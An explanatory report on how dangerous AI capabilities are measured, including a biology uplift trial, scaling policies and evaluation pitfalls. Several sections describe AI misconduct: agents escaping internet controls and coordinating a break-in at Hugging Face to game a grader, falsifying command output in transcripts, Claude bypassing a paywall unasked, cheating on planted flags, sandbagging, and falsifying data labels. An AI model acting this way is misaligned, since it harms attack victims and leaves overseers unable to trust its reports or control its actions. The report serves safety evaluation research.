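*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site tested whether LLMs help novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial involved a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

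The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for about the last two weeks. The automatic safety filters were off. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

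The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

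Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result but deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

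The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the central tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, though it counts against a very large one.

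The result is still surprising, because o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's authors notes in a piece for METR (2026). Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

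Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected a larger effect, predicting success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which suggests they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

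All these results come from models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers, and novices may now be better at using them, so the trial can't show how much Astra would help a novice.

### What such trials cost

These trials are valuable because they include the mistakes people make when using a model, but they are expensive. Active Site's participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time, not counting the cost of staff, equipment and materials. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate.

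Trials with people are also slow, so their results may not cover the newest models. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. OpenAI's framework therefore relies on quick, automated tests for every model it covers and uses slower studies, including laboratory trials, to check the tests' conclusions when necessary. But even if a trial supports the quick tests for one generation of models, those tests may be less informative about the next.

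Ethical limits make the trials less realistic. Researchers cannot let novices make a dangerous virus or let participants be persuaded to ruin themselves financially, so they use safer substitutes and small sums of money. Active Site also provided an equipped laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker starting from nothing. But its volunteers could not study the tasks between sessions or ask an expert for help, both of which a determined attacker could do.

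## What use outside tests shows

The ethical limits on trials with volunteers don't apply to everyday use and accidents, so these can show what models do to real systems and for people with their own aims. But they have no control group, so if a criminal breaks into a company with a model's help, nobody can rerun the attack without the model to see whether it would have failed. The public also learns only about events that someone noticed, recorded and decided to publish.

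Control groups are becoming harder to form even for harmless work. In a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps a great deal, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is likely a lower bound.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

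In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased research model. In ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI later reported that its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions from the campaign, over roughly four and a half days.

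OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate for six days at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

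The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours they worked out how to generate the hidden text that counts as proof of success, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic grader to reject proof obtained that way. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. Early news coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing solutions, which was a less common reason. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

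ExploitGym records whether one agent succeeds against one target. An agent with an impossible task fails whether it gives up after an hour or helps to break into a company. The score therefore did not measure how well the agents could organise. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents divided up the work they received. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this one agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. After one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, hundreds were using it within hours.

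The agents also kept a project going beyond the limits of a single run. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that set up the message board passed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. A token cap limits what one agent can do in a test, but it doesn't reliably indicate what a group can do if its members can share their progress.

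The break-in is weak evidence against OpenAI's judgement, in the GPT-5.6 system card, that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. Sol agents took part, but Greenblatt (2026) estimates, in a summary of the full investigation, that they accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and the unreleased model was the main one involved. The incident is better evidence that a conclusion about one agent working alone may not hold for hundreds working together.

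The incident also can't provide a success rate, because it was one campaign against one company. The 700 agents shared their discoveries, so they do not count as 700 separate attempts. The investigation also covered little more than the attack itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to 13. Greenblatt points out that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

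Even the transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command in at least 96 of them. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but an evaluator who relies on transcripts has to consider that a capable agent may try to alter them.

### Research speed at Anthropic

The models METR studied at Anthropic mostly assist people, whereas the agents in the break-in worked without them. OpenAI's tests of AI research do not measure the effect of such assistance. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic also gave them internal measures from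 several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

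| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative because it shows how much the answer depends on choices METR could have made differently. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

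Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says these models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

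### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just said in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold, but Cotra concluded from the public version of the assessment that it already had. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

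METR's estimate supports her conclusion but does not prove it, because the two comparisons use different baselines. METR measured the change from Anthropic's average pace over 19 months. If that period included an unusually slow stretch, the pace could have doubled relative to that average without doubling relative to the fastest sustained pace.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was compatible with that number, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's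 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders are left with the benchmark index, which on its own is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

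### Why staff report a twelvefold speed-up

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still adds one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast.

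Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output by adding labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster. The result depends heavily on the assumed balance. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, tripling output would take only about five times as much labour.

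The polls are weak support because staff voted with emoji in a chat program. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Code output is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that this would make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

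METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. A test of whether a model can do research alone could therefore give a low result at a company where AI has already doubled the pace of progress. Tests and observation agree better on which abilities are growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. However, METR's main public evidence is itself a set of benchmark scores, which makes this agreement less reassuring, because both approaches could miss slower progress in work that is hard to grade.

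### Flaws in real products and reports of misuse

Finding previously unknown flaws is unusually good evidence of a model's hacking ability, because the model cannot have learned them from its training data. The engineers and security specialists who worked on the same product without finding the flaws provide a rough comparison group. Astra's attacks on a current browser and operating system are evidence of this kind, and they are consistent with its high scores on hacking tests.

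However, a count of such flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many programs were searched. Ten flaws found in ten programs would be far more impressive than ten found in 10,000. The engineers may also never have looked closely at the code. The Astra results came from OpenAI's own experts, working under generous conditions that ordinary customers do not get.

Evidence of what customers actually obtain comes mainly from developers' published reports of misuse they have detected. These reports cover real people with real motives, but those caught may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 50 skilled attackers misuse a model, and the developer catches 90% of the amateurs and 20% of the skilled attackers. Its report would cover 900 amateurs and 10 skilled attackers, so about 1% would be skilled. Of the 140 people it missed, 40 would be skilled, or 29%.

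A misuse report also rarely shows how much the model helped, since the criminal might have succeeded with existing software. A developer cannot monitor people who run an openly available model on their own computers, so attackers who switch to such models disappear from its reports even though they haven't stopped.

Companies can also miss what happens on their own systems. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Some incidents are discovered during ordinary work. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to get vote counts from the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. METR has documented dozens of incidents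 across the major companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder. Without such logs, nobody can tell whether a rise in reported incidents means that models are behaving worse or that people are looking harder.

### Why few observed harms do not show a low capability

A capable model may cause little visible harm because its safeguards work, because few people with the necessary skills want to cause a catastrophe, or because victims do not know that an attacker used AI. Rare harms are also hard to count. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a very destructive attack, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that none succeeds in a given year is about 82%. If a new model raises each group's chance to 5%, the chance that none succeeds is still about 36%, so one quiet year would be weak evidence against a fivefold increase in the danger.

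If observers knew how many groups had tried, they could at least put an upper limit on the success rate. After 30 independent failures and no successes, for example, a rate above about 10% would be unlikely. But nobody has a reliable count of serious attempts, and failures with last year's models are weak evidence about this year's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so even a complete record of its misuse would cover only about three months.

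## Why a score can understate or overstate a capability

Developers decide whether to release a model mainly on the basis of test scores, because evidence from real use arrives too late. A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model's ability. It is too low if the model gets poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computing time, if it refuses to answer, or if it deliberately does badly. It is too high if the model saw the answers in training, finds them in the test environment or cheats, or if the grader is lenient.

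Testers can't assume that the two kinds of error cancel out, because they seldom know the size of either.

### How elicitation changes a score

To elicit a model's best performance, testers can write clearer instructions, supply a scaffold with better tools, allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks. These choices can determine the result. In ExploitBench, for example, GPT-5.5 reached the final step only with OpenAI's own scaffold.

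Computing time is the easiest of these to study, because testers can vary it and keep the rest of the test the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger budgets than usual on five difficult tests. The budget was 10 times the usual size on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), about 78 times on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and 625 times on HealthBench (a medical test). When the record of a model's work grew long, the scaffold replaced the early part with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per task.

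Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. So did scores on hacking tests taken from earlier experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, where a larger budget had improved results on the company network by up to 59%. Some of the other tests showed weaker gains. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate ability more with each generation and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so someone who tailored a scaffold to one kind of task might get even higher scores.

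In half of the attempts on the five main tests, the model learned whether each answer was right. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a programming test. Whether it is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an exploit works, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn whether a step worked.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on the hacking puzzles in Cybench rose unevenly with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. If other tests follow this pattern, results from small budgets understate models' skill at attack more than at defence, but two tests are too few to establish that.

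### What a lower bound cannot rule out

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better elicitation could bring out more capability than its testers saw. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't rule out success with different tools, instructions or a different budget.

Two successful attacks on hardened software can support the claim that a model has a dangerous ability. To claim from two failures that it lacks the ability, a developer also has to argue that better elicitation would not raise the score to the threshold. This argument is stronger when the score is far below the threshold. Astra came fairly close to the threshold on the virus-shell test, so better elicitation might have raised its score enough to reach it, but probably not on the virus-evolution test.

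A developer can also raise the budget and check whether the score levels off. But as McFadyen and colleagues point out, an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns. The conclusion can go out of date after release, when users with more time than the testers build better scaffolds for the same model.

Calling a score a "lower bound" is accurate only if nothing has inflated it. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, was not a lower bound on its skill with unfamiliar flaws.

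### Repeated attempts and small samples

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A developer could truthfully report either the 10% success rate per attempt or the 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

The success rate over many attempts matters more when failures have few consequences and success is easy to recognise. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can test many versions and keep one that works. A novice with ten different answers to a laboratory question may not know which one is right, so the success rate for a single attempt is more relevant.

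The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every attempt. But an average can combine tasks the model always solves with tasks it never solves, as with METR's tasks. Readers therefore need results for each task to know how much additional attempts would help.

A few runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. If that rate is p, the probability of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the Zero Energy network therefore support a true rate above about 78% on that network, with 95% one-sided confidence. Twelve failures in 12 runs would likewise support a rate below about 22%.

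That second result is not very reassuring, because a model with a 22% success rate would probably succeed at least once in ten attempts.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A large company could afford this for one important test but might hesitate to do it for every task and every version of a model. These limits account only for chance. If the model had a poor scaffold, 299 failures would be precise evidence of how it performs with that scaffold, but the model might do better with a good one.

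### Contamination, cheating and lenient grading

Contamination makes a model look better at solving new problems than it is. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem Astra can solve without written reasoning, judging difficulty by how long people take to solve it. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the institute warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. Memorised answers are a particular problem for this kind of test because a model can recall them without reasoning.

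A memorized answer can still be dangerous. If a company has not fixed an old flaw, an attacker gains as much from a model that has memorized the exploit as from one that works it out. Contamination therefore distorts measures of a model's skill at finding new attacks more than measures of how much it helps someone use old ones.

Cheating can mislead testers even more. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI chose ExploitGym tasks that were extremely hard or impossible and planted a second flag in the software around each one, outside the assigned target. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these forbidden locations in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of attempts. A grader that accepted any flag might have ranked Sol far above Astra. Because the tasks were so hard, these rates are weak evidence of how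 either model behaves on ordinary ones.

Testers should not simply ignore runs in which a model cheats. OpenAI likens the effort needed to reach the planted flags to that needed for some easier ExploitGym tasks, so a model that reaches one has shown some hacking ability, though not the ability the task was meant to measure. How testers count such runs can change a result greatly, as METR's three very different time horizons for Sol show.

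Lenient rules can inflate a score even when the model doesn't cheat. A model that can keep submitting answers and learns each time whether it was right will eventually pass any multiple-choice question. McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty tasks lower scores instead. If a tenth of a test's problems have no solution, a model can score at most 90%.

### How often models recognise a test

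*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test as a test. The researchers gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

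Even a score of 0.89 is roughly what a model would get if it recognised 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real work for a test. If such a model did badly whenever it suspected a test, it would also do badly in a fifth of its real work, and its users might notice.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Other measurements therefore check for signs that the model is aware of being tested while it works.

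| Model | Setting | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated programming work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulated work | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | 43% |

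The OpenAI models' figures count remarks in their written reasoning. The Anthropic figure comes from signals inside the model that investigators linked to a particular choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The same audit gave 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Because the methods differ, readers can compare models within each set of tests but can't use these figures to rank Mythos 5.2 against Astra.

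A model's written remarks can fail to show that it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six openly available models represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently in their internal activity. The remarks can also suggest that a model is being tested when it is not. At OpenAI, 0.76% of records of real programming work contained signs that a model thought it was in a test.

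### What awareness does to capability scores

Recognising a test makes a model's score wrong only if the model also changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that the ability to detect a test and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its capability score. As Li and colleagues note, the model might deliberately underperform, or it might use its knowledge of the test to cheat. It might also become more honest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempts models to cheat. When the experimenter added a line telling the models that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If the grader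 counted cheating as success, awareness would lower Fable 5.2's score and make it more accurate, but the test would then overstate how honestly the model works elsewhere. The result is tentative and comes from one environment.

Developers publish little about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 showed such awareness without estimating how much its behaviour changed or in which direction. OpenAI did one check for such an effect in its simulated programming work, where Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was about 57% after OpenAI excluded cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's better behaviour, though unstated awareness might. Because the check measured behaviour rather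 than ability, it does not show how much awareness changes scores in hacking or biology.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can sandbag only if it is able to do badly on purpose and has a reason to. There is strong evidence that models are able to. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size would have taken Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench from 48% to about 33%, below the threshold of 36.4%, though its virology score would still have been above the threshold. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

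Because these models were following instructions, the experiment does not show that they would sandbag on their own. Evidence that they would is much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In a simulated study of AI welfare set up by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Falsifying data is different from failing a test on purpose, but both corrupt results.

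The slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the High biology tests worried Mowshowitz, but it is weak evidence of sandbagging because chance or a change in the model's training could also have caused it. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because testers who cannot reliably detect sandbagging would miss some of it.

### Remedies and their limits

| Problem | Common remedy | What remains uncertain |
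|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Better scaffolds and larger budgets | Whether someone will find a still better method |
| Refusals | A helpful-only model | Whether the extra training changed its ability |
| Chance | More attempts | Results on other tasks |
| Contamination | New or private tasks | Whether they are as difficult as the old ones |
| Cheating | People or AI judges who read the transcripts | Mistakes by judges, misleading transcripts |
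| Evaluation awareness | Tests that resemble real work | Whether the model recognises them anyway |
| Sandbagging | Further training, cautious upper estimates | How much ability is still hidden |

Correcting one error can make another worse. A larger budget gives a model more time both to solve a task honestly and to find a shortcut, so testers who raise the budget need to check more carefully for cheating.

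Evaluators can largely avoid open refusals by testing a helpful-only version of a model. Anthropic used one to measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign, and it did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. But a helpful-only version can differ from the ordinary model in more than its refusals. Astra's helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one on the protein test and better on the cell-entry test. In such cases OpenAI uses the higher score, a sensible precaution against underestimating a model.

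The model can also change while outsiders are testing it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It reported that an early version without the external biological filters rarely refused one set of harmful requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The tests led to an improvement, but a score from the first version could have misled readers about the second.

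Realistic tests are easier to build for programming than for biology. OpenAI simulated its employees' work by letting a model continue real tasks with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A direct question about making a dangerous virus is hard to disguise as routine work, so awareness of being tested will probably remain common in biology tests.

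A model may sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. OpenAI's framework proposes that testers either draw out the model's full ability despite sandbagging or make a conservative upper estimate of what it could do. Testers can train the model on similar tasks and reward correct answers, which may bring out an ability it was withholding. But a higher score may instead reflect something the model learned from the training, and if the score stays low, the model may lack the ability or may have resisted the training.

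An upper estimate is hard to calculate for a different reason. Testers can see a refusal and count it as a correct answer, as OpenAI does in biology, but they can't tell a deliberate mistake from an ordinary one. If they treated every mistake as deliberate and counted it as correct, every model would score 100%, so they have to guess how many mistakes were deliberate.

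## The scales developers use

A long list of imperfect scores is hard to act on, so developers sort their models into levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Most companies define these thresholds in words rather than test scores.

Companies sometimes use the same word for different abilities, or attach different duties to similar abilities. A company's rating therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know that company's scale.

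### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI rated each model both before and after adding safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or lower to be released and high or lower to be developed further. OpenAI's obligations were the same for low and medium models. In April 2025 the company dropped the low and medium levels and kept high and critical, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

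The meaning of "High" also changed. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High with its safeguards in place. The current levels describe only a model's ability, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. It can therefore release a High model, or even a Critical one such as Astra, once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI defines the levels High and Critical for each of three fields. High now means a model significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm. Critical means it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

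| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
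| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Each Critical definition has two parts, and a model needs to meet only one. In biology, one part concerns help for an expert and the other concerns work the model does alone with laboratory equipment. The prediction tests OpenAI ran on Astra relate mainly to the expert part. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

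At High, OpenAI must secure the model to a set standard in all three fields. For biology and hacking, it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. For hacking alone, it must have safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that could break through OpenAI's own monitoring would undermine the company's control of every other risk.

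A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls, so when GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level in November 2026, the rating did not by itself add a duty to guard against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expressed concern that only the hacking category triggers such safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI may also require a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any field and can carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. But this "long-range autonomy" is one of five research categories for which OpenAI has set no levels, so it is unclear when the duty would begin.

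OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not define that standard, so OpenAI had to work one out when Astra approached Critical for hacking. In August 2026 it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Monitors examine the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

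On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then it had strengthened the safeguards, and it released the model two days later. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI decides that it has specified adequate safeguards.

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026, but probably not for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages: closed environments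 during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules but does not replace the High and Critical levels.

### How Anthropic moved from safety levels to separate thresholds

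Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched each capability level with the protections it required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

A label such as ASL-2 originally described both a model and its protections. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, so that capability thresholds described what a model can do and ASLs described only the safeguards. Five months later it dropped its commitment to define tests one level ahead, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If a model is close to a dangerous ability in biology but far from one in AI research, a single number for the whole model would be misleading.

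The thresholds became harder to apply. One threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned a model's ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set the thresholds.

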